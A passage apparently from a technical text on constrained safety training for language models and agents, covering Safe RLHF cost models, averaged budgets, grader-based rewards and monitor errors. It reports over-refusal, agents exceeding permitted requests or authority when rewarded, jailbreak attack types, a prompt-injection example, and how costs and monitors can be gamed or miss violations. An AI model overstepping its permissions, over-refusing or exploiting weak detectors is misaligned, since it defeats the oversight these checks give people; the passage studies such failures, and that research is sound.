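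The same calculation for safety labels gives a ceiling of about 90%, yet the first cost model matched 95.62% of labels in its test data. This may be partly because the agreement figure comes from a later and larger dataset. Annotators may also tend to make the same mistakes. A network can learn a shared mistake and score well for repeating it, so accuracy on these labels is an unreliable guide to accuracy about harm.

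### The cost model's loss

The cost model starts as a copy of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number $C(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. A positive number means the answer is harmful, and a negative number means it is safe.

For each pair of answers, let $y_w$ be the one that the annotator ranked as more harmful and $y_l$ the other. Let $s$ be $+1$ for an answer labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. Leaving out a small term that discourages extreme scores, the loss for the pair is

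$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the ranking, which is small when the more harmful answer has a clearly higher cost. The other two terms use the safety labels. Each is small when an unsafe answer has a cost well above zero or a safe answer has a cost well below zero.

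Only the label terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Suppose both answers in a pair are unsafe and the network gives them costs of 3 and 1. The ranking term is 0.13 and the label terms are 0.05 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If the network lowers both costs by 2, to 1 and −1, the ranking term stays at 0.13 because the difference between the costs is the same. But the second answer now has a negative cost, which marks it as safe, so its label term rises to 1.31 and the total to 1.75. The rankings teach the network which of two unsafe answers is worse.

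Dai and colleagues explain the label terms by imagining an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labeling an answer unsafe then means ranking it as more harmful than this imaginary one. Under this interpretation, a cost of 3 means a 95% chance that an annotator would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −3 means a 5% chance.

### From every answer to the average answer

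Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, which in symbols is

$$C(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ the model may give.}$$

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d .$$

The budget $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. The stricter budget leaves a margin but doesn't restore the original requirement.

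An average is weaker here than in Safety Gym, because this cost can be negative. A robot that stays far from every hazard has a cost of 0, which can't cancel a collision elsewhere. A very firm refusal can cancel a harmful answer. Suppose a model gives nine refusals with a cost of −6 each and one set of dangerous instructions with a cost of 14. The average is

$$\frac{9\times(-6)+14}{10}=-4,$$

which is within even the stricter budget. If training then made the refusals firmer, at −8 each, the one harmful answer could have a cost of up to 42 before the average rose above −3. Nobody is better protected by the firmer refusals, because the chance that an annotator would object to them was already well below 1%.

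Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They also trained a model whose average cost was below the limit from the start, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer, because the model already satisfied that constraint.

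Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) give another real example in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a model under the same kind of constraint, but without reinforcement learning. The version they recommended had an average cost of −0.58, just inside the limit of 0, with a spread of 16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, about 49% of the answers would be on the harmful side of zero. For an ordinary fine-tuned model in the study, with an average of 10.63 and a spread of 19.72, the same estimate is about 70%. The constraint probably did reduce harm, but calling the model "within budget" is misleading if almost half of its answers score as harmful.

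### Three rounds of training

The experiments began with Alpaca-7B, an early assistant that gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts. Three successive rounds of Safe RLHF produced new versions called Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

Training followed the Lagrangian loop with one change to the multiplier. Dai and colleagues updated its logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\lambda_{\text{old}}\,(\text{average cost}-d).$$

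With $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.04$ and a budget of −3, an average cost of −1 raises $\lambda$ to 1.08 and an average of −5 lowers it to 0.92. The multiplier can approach zero but never reach it, so cost always has some influence. The average cost is a running average over recent answers, which makes the update less sensitive to a single unusual batch.

On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. They also rated Beaver-v3's answers more helpful, with a reported gain of 364 Elo points, which means it would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons with Alpaca-7B. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the gain was 245 points, or a win rate of about 80%.

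These improvements are large and don't depend on the cost model's own scores. But Dai and colleagues built the evaluation set themselves, partly from the same kinds of attack they had used in training. The harm judgements also came from the project's own annotators, so the test would miss any blind spot the annotators shared.

### New prompts and labels for each round

Dai and colleagues collected new data and trained a new cost model before each round. By the second round, the language model handled most of the original safety prompts well, so its answers to them contained few violations to learn from. The researchers therefore spent time attacking the latest model, a practice called red-teaming, and added the prompts that worked. They found four types of successful attack:

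- The model refused but included harmful information in the refusal.
- It played a character or accepted an imaginary situation in which harmful statements seemed appropriate.
- It followed an instruction to explain the advantages of something harmful.
- It followed a complicated instruction, such as a request to put a discriminatory rule into a computer program.

Old labels are a poor guide to such answers. Suppose nearly every first-round answer beginning "I cannot answer this question" was safe. A cost model could learn to treat those words as a sign of safety. Training would then favour answers that begin with them, including those that go on to give the information. Beaver-v1 gave such an answer when asked about murder weapons. The cost model can learn that the opening words don't make an answer safe only from new labels on new answers.

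The accuracy of the three cost models is consistent with this:

| Round | Budget | Correct harmlessness rankings | Correct safe and unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| 2 | −3 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | −3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |

The share of answers that the cost model labeled wrongly rose from about 4% in the first round to about 15% in the second. The second test was probably harder, because each cost model was tested on data from its own round. Alpaca-7B's answers tended to be plainly harmful or plainly harmless, while the later models produced more answers near the boundary. The higher error rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the second cost model was worse than the first.

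Dai and colleagues later trained one cost model on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds. It labelled 85.83% of test answers correctly, and they used it to compare finished models. They could not have trained with it from the beginning because its data came from models that did not exist then.

### Comparison with fixed penalties

To test whether the multiplier needed to change during training, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalties per unit of cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared these models' answers with Alpaca-7B's. Penalties of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective to the detriment of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

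This supports adjusting the penalty automatically, but it doesn't prove that every fixed penalty would fail. The theoretical objection to fixed penalties is weaker for language models than it was for the courier robot, because RLHF also penalises drift from the starting model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy for a given $\lambda$:

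$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. The formula makes an answer more likely than before if its reward is high relative to its cost.

If a courier initially takes each route half of the time, the probability of the fast route becomes $\sigma\big((6-50\lambda)/\beta\big)$, which is exactly one half at $\lambda=0.12$. The fixed penalty now has a single best policy, whose average cost is 25, as the budget requires. Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the average cost never increases as $\lambda$ rises.

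In theory, then, some fixed penalty should do as well as the changing multiplier. That penalty may lie between two of the seven values tested, or adjusting the multiplier during training may have helped in ways the theory doesn't cover. Even if a fixed penalty would do as well, using the multiplier means developers don't have to search for the right one, which could change with every new cost model.

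### Comparison with a plain classifier

A simpler source of cost would be a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. Ji and colleagues tested this with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. They used either the highest or the average of the 14 probabilities as the cost. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with Alpaca-7B.

| Source of the cost | Wins for helpfulness | Wins for harmlessness |
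|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |

The average does badly because it can penalize an answer that may be harmless more than one that is certainly harmful. An answer that certainly falls into exactly one of the 14 categories has an average of 1/14, or 0.07, while an answer with a 20% probability in every category has an average of 0.20. Ji and colleagues point out that an answer with several kinds of harm isn't necessarily worse than an answer with one.

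Taking the highest probability avoids this problem but gives little information about severity. If two answers have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, the policy gains almost nothing by moving from the worse answer to the less harmful one. The rankings train the cost model to separate such answers, so the policy can improve gradually even while all its answers to a prompt are unsafe. Dai and colleagues found a similar disadvantage when they used a classifier's raw output, before it was converted to a probability. Because that output can grow without limit, their result suggests that the missing information about severity matters more than the compressed scale.

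### How successors changed the cost

Peng and colleagues addressed safety compensation by setting every negative cost to zero:

$$C^+(x,y)=\max\big(0,\,C(x,y)\big).$$

In the earlier example, the nine refusals then have a cost of zero, the harmful answer still has a cost of 14, and the average is 1.4. The average can reach zero only if the cost model rates every answer as safe. During training, safe answers affect only the policy's helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur the cost penalty. This works much like the gate in ShieldVLA. The weight on the cost never decreases, but it has an upper limit.

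They compared this method, RePO, with a released Safe RLHF model. The released Beaver cost model supplied both the cost signal used to train RePO and the scores in the second and third columns.

| Model | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
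| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |

The Safe RLHF model was far inside its budget, yet the cost model rated more than 9% of its answers harmful. RePO reduced this to about 4%. Because RePO trained directly on the sign of the cost model's scores, GPT-4's ratings are better evidence, and they also favour RePO by a wide margin. A similar comparison on the smaller Llama 3.2-3B had the same outcome. But setting negative costs to zero does not correct for violations the cost model misses. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of −2, RePO treats it as safe and trains the policy to make such answers more helpful.

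*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), a successor to Safe RLHF, simplifies the cost model by dropping the label terms and training on the harmfulness rankings alone. It also adds a statistical test before accepting a model. Its plots still use zero as the boundary of harm, although rankings alone don't determine where that boundary lies. Developers who train this way need some labelled answers to find out where harm begins.

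Other researchers changed the constraint or the kind of data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. Chittepu and colleagues describe two other methods. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. BeaverTails-V extends the separate helpfulness and safety judgements to questions about images. According to *SGM* (2025), it has 9 broad categories of harm and 20 narrower ones.

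Chittepu and colleagues' method, published in 2026, leaves the language model unchanged. The simplest version generates several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest value of $R-\lambda C$. Suppose one answer has a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2. With $\lambda=0.2$, their values are 5.2 and 3.4, so the method returns the first. With $\lambda=1$, their values are 2 and 5, so it returns the second.

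A search over a small set of sample prompts finds the $\lambda$ that meets the budget. Developers can therefore tighten the budget without retraining the language model, and its answers don't drift from those the cost model was trained on. But the program still picks the best-scoring answer, which favors harmful answers whose cost the cost model underestimates. The constraint still limits only the average cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. In the tests, choosing among complete answers worked better than steering each word and came close to methods that retrain the model.

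### Errors in the released cost model

Researchers still use the Beaver cost model to evaluate models. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), for example, uses it to score harmfulness, although the paper replaces GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5.1 to compare answers. Errors in the cost model therefore affect the reported safety of models otherwise unrelated to Safe RLHF.

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the Beaver models against human judgements of 100 answers. On harmlessness, Beaver agreed with people 87% of the time, compared with 82% for Llama Guard 4, a dedicated safety classifier, and 91% for GPT-4o. With only 100 answers, the 95% interval for Beaver runs from about 79% to 92%, so the test can't establish which judge is best. The human raters were volunteer researchers from the same institution, a narrow group, but they were not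 the annotators whose labels trained the model.

Agreement of 87% seems high for a model from 2023, and it is close to the accuracy in the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF. But it doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms, and the difference matters a lot once a policy is mostly safe. Suppose 2.45% of 1,000 answers are harmful, as for Beaver-v3, and the cost model misclassifies 13% of both harmful and harmless answers. It would catch about 21 of the 25 harmful answers and flag about 127 harmless ones. Roughly six out of seven penalties would fall on harmless answers, and the policy could avoid those penalties by refusing more often.

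In Peng and colleagues' figures, the cost model rated 90.58% of the Safe RLHF model's answers safe, while GPT-4 rated only 51.16% safe. Much larger errors in the cost model could explain at most part of this gap, because harder prompts or a stricter judge must account for some of it. Most of the prompts that GPT-4 judged came from other datasets, and even Alpaca-7B dropped from 43.99% to 23.74% between the two tests. Having both judges rate the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from the cost model.

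The evidence on over-refusal is also indirect. In Peng and colleagues' test, the Safe RLHF model's average reward was 0.71 lower than Alpaca-7B's. Of the five models Liu and colleagues compared, Beaver-v1 had the lowest cost (−11.64) and the lowest reward (0.39). Both results are consistent with over-refusal, although human annotators in the original study found the Beaver models more helpful than Alpaca-7B. The prompts in all three studies came mostly from collections of dangerous questions, where a low helpfulness score may reflect a proper refusal. A direct measure of over-refusal would count refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

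## Written safety rules applied by a grading model

The cost model in Safe RLHF learned what counts as harm from human judgements, which go out of date when developers change their policy. Developers can instead write the policy down and have a second language model, the grader, check each answer against it during training. A grader resembles a rule checker for traffic law, but it can apply rules that nobody could write as a formula, such as "a refusal should not be judgemental", and its verdicts are less reliable.

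### From a policy to a number

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method from OpenAI. In one of their experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a habit often means collecting new labels. With written rules, the researchers can edit the rule. The method works as follows:

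1. The policy assigns each prompt a type of response. The model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy, for example when a user mentions wanting to die.
2. The researchers split good and bad behaviour into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "criticises the user's request".
3. The grader reads the prompt and the answer and judges each proposition. The program records the probability of "yes" as a number between 0 and 1.
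4. The program multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate which of five classes the answer belongs to, from "ideal" to "disallowed content".
5. It gives each of these numbers, $\phi_i$, a weight $w_i$ and adds the total to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i .$$

Mu and colleagues split the policy into narrow statements because they found that language models judge these more accurately than a whole policy at once. On answers the researchers had labelled themselves, average accuracy also rose with the grader's size, from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4.

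The weights come from machine-written examples. For a prompt that the model should refuse, another model writes one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. For every pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(b)-R_{\text{total}}(a)\big),$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives forbidden instructions 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The grader gives the refusal a 0.9 probability of being ideal and the instructions a 0.9 probability of being disallowed. With weights of 1 and −1, the totals are 1.4 for the refusal and 1.1 for the instructions, so the loss is 0.7. With weights of 2 and −2, the totals are 2.3 and 0.2, and the loss is zero. Fitting all the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop.

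### Comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three models trained with different safety data. Members of the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training data | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
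| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is an average of the first two columns that falls sharply if either is low. Rule-based rewards have the best F1 score, mostly because they led to far fewer unnecessary refusals than the human labels. But the human labels had an avoidable flaw, because only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The first model trained on them refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. The researchers then added refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows the results of that second training. A better-balanced set of human labels might have narrowed the gap further.

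The F1 score also ranks the helpfulness-only model above the one trained with human safety labels. On a public set of unsafe prompts, about 31% of the helpfulness-only model's answers contained disallowed content, compared with 4% for rule-based rewards and 0.2% for human labels. A developer who could accept disallowed content in at most 1% of these answers would have to choose the model trained with human labels, despite its lower F1 score.

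### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI later moved from judging whether a prompt should be refused to judging whether the answer is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why, using two prompts that request the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the other.

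Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, has one grader score the answer's safety $s$ against the written policy and another score its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r=h\times s .$$

Safe alternatives and clear explanations also count as helpful. Suppose full instructions for something dangerous have $h=1$ and $s=0$, a general explanation has $h=0.7$ and $s=1$, and a bare refusal has $h=0.1$ and $s=1$. The rewards are 0, 0.7 and 0.1, so training favours the general explanation.

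In a controlled experiment, two models differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers from the safe-completion model as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its mistakes also tended to be less serious. Comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3 gave a similar result, although those models differ in many other ways. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

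Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the reward doesn't enforce any constraint. If the grader considers a very detailed answer a borderline violation, with $h=1$ and $s=0.8$, the answer gets a reward of 0.8, higher than the safe explanation's 0.7. A policy that rarely commits severe violations can also score higher on average than one that never does, as it can under NAVSIM's multiplied driving score.

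A separate safety score or rule-based reward is a constraint only if training enforces a budget on it. With the weights of 2 and −2 above, forbidden instructions that score 5 for helpfulness would total 3.2, more than the ideal refusal's 2.3.

### Enforcing a budget on a grader's scores

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) enforced two budgets on a small vision-language model that answers questions about images. The average probability of harmful help on harmful prompts and the average probability of refusal on harmless ones each had to stay below 10%. A small open language model supplied both probabilities, and each budget had its own Lagrange multiplier.

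The first attempt barely worked because the grader overestimated refusals. On harmless prompts, its average refusal probability was 18%, while the labelled rate was 2%. If a grader overestimates a rate by $b$, a multiplier that settles above zero holds the true rate at the budget minus $b$. With a budget of 0.10 and an overestimate of 0.16, the true rate would have to be $0.10-0.16=-0.06$, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing, even though the model rarely refused harmless prompts.

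This error can occur even when the grader ranks answers well, because the multiplier depends on the average score. Han therefore labelled a few hundred answers from training and fitted a curve that converts the grader's scores into realistic probabilities without changing their order. On new adversarial prompts, 8.9% of answers were harmful without a budget, 7.6% with a budget using uncorrected scores and 4.8% with a budget using corrected scores, averaged over three training runs.

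The learning algorithm caused a second problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to one prompt and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards. On a harmful prompt, where the reward and the penalty both depend on the harm score, raising the multiplier increases the differences and the spread by the same factor, so the change has no effect. With this standard scaling, the corrected budget left 10.2% of answers harmful, no better than with no budget. The 4.8% came from a version that scales the reward and the cost separately.

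Whether a run meets its budget also depends on which judge counts the violations. For one corrected run, a judge given only the text labeled 7.1% of answers harmful, while a judge also given the image labeled 12.6% harmful. A human check of 200 answers suggested a rate of about 8.2%, closer to the text-only judge's figure.

### What "certifiable" rests on

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a learned cost with a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier. The paper argues that the original Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the answer was to call a locksmith or wait. The original model gave this answer a harm score of 0.80, apparently because it mentioned a lockpick, while the new cost model gave it 0.05.

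The new model is a 7-billion-parameter language model with a classifier on top. It was trained on 2,500 prompt-answer pairs labeled safe or unsafe, including harmless answers that contain sensitive words. The researchers describe the use of these examples as grounding the cost in meaning. The labels depend on the answer's content, not the user's intent, so anything that could help a criminal counts as unsafe.

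They also argue that rankings can make a cost model classify safe answers as unsafe, because five answers have ten pairwise comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons might outweigh the labels. This argument seems overstated, because a ranking concerns only the differences between costs. A cost model can give five safe answers costs from −5 to −1 and satisfy both the ranking and the labels. The loss that Dai and colleagues used also includes both answers' labels in every comparison.

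In a test on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the new cost model marked 786 as safe, and human experts judged 714 of those safe. The old cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts judged 86 of those safe. The new model raised far fewer false alarms, but it passed 72 unsafe answers, while the old model passed 8. For a safety limit, missed violations matter more than false alarms. The old model's result is surprisingly poor, since its labels matched people's on 87 of 100 answers in the test by Zhu, Li and colleagues. A different cut-off between safe and unsafe may explain part of the difference.

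The training objective subtracts a penalty only when the average cost is over budget:

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

This works better for the courier robot than the fixed penalty on every unit of cost, which failed. With $\lambda=0.2$ and a budget of 25, always taking the fast route scores $10-0.2\times25=5$, always taking the slow one scores 4, and taking each half of the time scores 7, so the half-and-half policy is now the best one, as it should be.

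The certificate is a theorem about the policy that maximises this objective. The best policy within budget has no penalty, so the maximising policy must score at least as well. It can exceed the budget only if its extra reward is at least as large as the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the excess is therefore at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. With rewards up to 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 requires a penalty weight of 200. The paper also allows rewards down to $-R_{\max}$, and by this argument the same guarantee then needs twice the weight.

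The "certifiable" guarantee holds only if training finds the exact optimum and the penalty is large enough, and it covers only the average of the learned cost. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate penalty by experiment and didn't use $R_{\max}$.

Human reviewers preferred the new model to Safe RLHF for harmlessness in about 59% of comparisons and for helpfulness in about 54%, counting ties as half. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the new cost model classified 14 of the new model's answers as unsafe and 98 of Safe RLHF's. The human comparison shows a much smaller improvement, but it is better evidence because the cost model had also supplied the training signal.

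### Predicting cost from a sentence

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to follow rules written in ordinary language, without giving the algorithm the true cost. GPT-3.5 first shortens the user's rule to its essential meaning. A smaller language model then converts the rule and a written description of the current situation into embeddings (lists of numbers). If the cosine similarity between the two embeddings exceeds a threshold, such as 0.4, the step receives a cost of 1. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier keeps the total predicted cost within a limit.

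On a grid with lava, water and grass, the prediction caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of the steps it flagged were real violations. For every 100 true violations, it missed 2 and raised about 11 false alarms, giving a measured cost of 109. At those error rates, a policy held to a measured cost of 25 would have a true cost of about 23. The errors make the policy slightly too cautious, which may be why some policies were safer than those trained on the true cost.

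Shortening the rule first cut the robot's violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode on a map with a single safe path through lava. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the robot had broken the rule worked less well, although both models are now old.

The method avoids the true cost function but still depends on accurate descriptions. In these experiments, a program used templates to write the descriptions from the simulator's observations, so the language model had to match "lava" in a rule with "lava" in a description. A system using camera images would first have to recognise the lava. Similarity is also an odd test for violations, since "the robot avoided the lava" may resemble "do not touch lava" as closely as a description of a real violation does.

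### Costs from an agent's actions

A language model that works as an agent runs commands, edits files and calls online services. Its actions leave a log, which software can check directly. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, used such logs to train a 4-billion-parameter model to use no more authority than a task needs. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside services.)

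A program called the broker handles every action. Before execution, it reads the command and its targets and estimates the authority involved. It then runs permitted actions in an isolated environment and examines what changed, using file comparisons, process records and service logs. It scores six kinds of authority from 0 to 1: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and leaving lasting changes. For each kind, it keeps the highest value from the whole episode, $z$, and subtracts the level that the task requires, $z_{\text{req}}$:

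$$\text{excess}=\max(0,\;z-z_{\text{req}}).$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest a bug fix, and the agent edits the file instead. If the edit scores 0.6 for changing data and the task requires 0, the excess is 0.6. If the user had asked for the edit, the same action would have no excess. Blocked attempts count too, because they show what the agent tried to do.

The main terms of the reward are

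$$R=0.60\,S+0.20\,E-0.20\,P-0.75\,B+\dots,$$

where $S$ is task success, $E$ is the quality of the evidence the agent gathered, $P$ is the penalty for excess authority and $B$ is the severity of blocked actions. There is no budget. An agent that succeeds with $P=0.5$ earns 0.70, while one that gathers the evidence, stays within its authority and fails earns 0.20. Overstepping therefore pays if it makes success likely enough.

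On 500 new tasks, the share of episodes that succeeded safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share that succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Most of the improvement in safe success came from completing more tasks, since the original model failed in about 31% of episodes. Tu and Tu trained three versions and reported the full results for the best one. On a smaller test, its safe success rate was 97.6%, while the other two reached about 86%. The method clearly helped, but a developer who trained only one model should expect a smaller improvement.

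Shen (2026, *Shortcuts and Boundaries*) studied tasks in which breaking a rule gets more useful work done. In one, an agent completes computing jobs under a rule that limits its external requests. The system doesn't block requests over the limit, and making them gets more jobs done. Shen trained one model on the work alone and another with a fixed penalty of 1 for any episode whose log contained a violation. Each figure below comes from 48 attempts.

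| Measure | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts over the request limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Task completed with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the strict limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a higher limit (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model learned to break the rule when trained on the reward, even though the reward measured real work correctly. The penalty mostly prevented this, and the model still used extra requests when it had permission.

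A fixed penalty can work here because Shen built the tasks so that the possible gain from cheating is known. If the best permitted run earns 0.6 and the best forbidden one earns 0.9, any penalty above 0.3 makes the permitted run score higher. After training, there were still four violations in 48 attempts, but none earned more than the best permitted run, so they look more like mistakes than attempts to exploit the reward. Since each episode has a cost of 0 or 1, developers could easily replace the penalty with a budget for the share of episodes that contain a violation.

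### Exact checks and judgements

Software can determine from a complete log whether an agent deleted a file. Whether the user authorised the deletion depends on what the request meant. Many checks on agents combine an exact fact with a judgement of this kind:

| Exact check | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Did the agent delete the file? | Did "clean up this folder" authorise the deletion? |
| Did it open a patient's record? | Did the task require that record? |
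| Did it send data to an outside address? | Was the recipient entitled to the data? |
| Did the tests pass? | Did the tests cover what the user wanted? |

Even an exact check can miss a violation if it examines only the final state. Tau-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares a hash of the final database with the hash for the correct result. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) uses it to train agents. The comparison detects a wrong refund but would miss an agent reading another customer's record, because reading doesn't change the database. Shen's checks cover the whole history for this reason, so an agent can't erase a violation by undoing it later.

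Other checks use an exact test to approximate a judgement. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) flags tool calls that request protected data or contain words such as "evade" and "bypass". These rules always give the same verdict for the same call, but a doctor's note about bypass surgery could trigger them. They flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. If developers used them as a cost and allowed violations in at most 1% of runs, even an agent that never misbehaved would exceed that limit.

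*HazardAuditor* (2026) judges each action against the task the agent was given. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to send out a password, an agent that reads the page and ignores the instruction is safe, but one that tries to send the password is unsafe, even if the attempt fails. Searching the log for the instruction would flag both agents.

Tu and Tu made authorisation checkable by deciding in advance how much authority each task needs, and Shen did so by writing permissions as limits and conditions. Software can then apply these permissions exactly, but people still have to set them correctly. If a reviewer gives a task too much authority, the log records an unnecessary deletion as permitted.

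Permissions can also change while the agent works. In one of Shen's tasks, the agent prepares a correct file and gets it approved, and then the owner changes the approval rules. Publishing the file under the old approval is now a violation, even though the file is still correct. Models trained only to complete the work finished such tasks without a violation in 53.1% of attempts. For models also trained with the penalty, on different tasks, the rate was 89.1%. Shen's program could detect these violations because it recorded every change of permission. If an owner changed the rules in a conversation outside the log, the same check would accept the old approval.

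## How errors in the cost weaken a constraint guarantee

Sensors, labellers, classifiers and rule checkers all flag some safe behaviour and miss some violations. False alarms can make a budget impossible to meet, and missed violations can let an unsafe policy meet it.

### False alarms that make a budget impossible

Suppose a delivery robot may break a safety rule in at most 1% of its episodes, and its monitor wrongly flags 2% of safe episodes. A perfectly safe robot then has a measured violation rate of 2%, double the budget. As long as the robot keeps working, the multiplier keeps rising, and eventually the penalty outweighs the reward for making deliveries. If the monitor raises fewer false alarms when the robot stands still, training will favour standing still, as happened with the cars that stayed parked under a flat takeover cost. If false alarms are equally common whatever the robot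 does, standing still doesn't lower the measured rate, and the growing penalty mostly adds noise to training.

Han found that the true rate settles at the budget minus the scorer's overestimate, but this holds only if the multiplier ends up between zero and its maximum. If the multiplier falls to zero, the constraint has no effect. If it reaches its maximum, that maximum, rather than the budget, determines how cautious the policy becomes.

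Han deliberately distorted a scorer's probabilities without changing how it ranked answers. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 turns 0.1 into about 0.5, and cubing it turns 0.1 into 0.001. With the inflated scores, both multipliers reached their maximum of 10 in all three training runs. With the deflated scores, the constraint became inactive in all three, and 12.2% of answers to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores.

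False alarms can also cause harm directly. A larger model already met Han's budgets for harm and refusals. Training it with the scorer that overestimated refusals raised its share of harmful answers from 3.7% to 4.7%, probably because the model learned to refuse less.

In robot planning, false alarms can stop a robot from finishing its task. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tests a planner that steers a simulated robot around an obstacle. With random noise in the measured distances, the robot stopped short of its goal because the planner detected unsafe regions that didn't exist. The same happened when a network had learned the distances from only half of the workspace. When the planner's model of the robot's speed was wrong, the robot clipped the obstacle instead.

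### How training shifts violations towards weak detectors

Suppose a household robot can cause two kinds of violation. The monitor detects 95% of collisions with furniture (hazard A) but only 30% of spilled drinks (hazard B), and it raises no false alarms. At the start of training, hazard A makes up 90% of violations, so the overall detection rate is

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.30=88.5\%.$$

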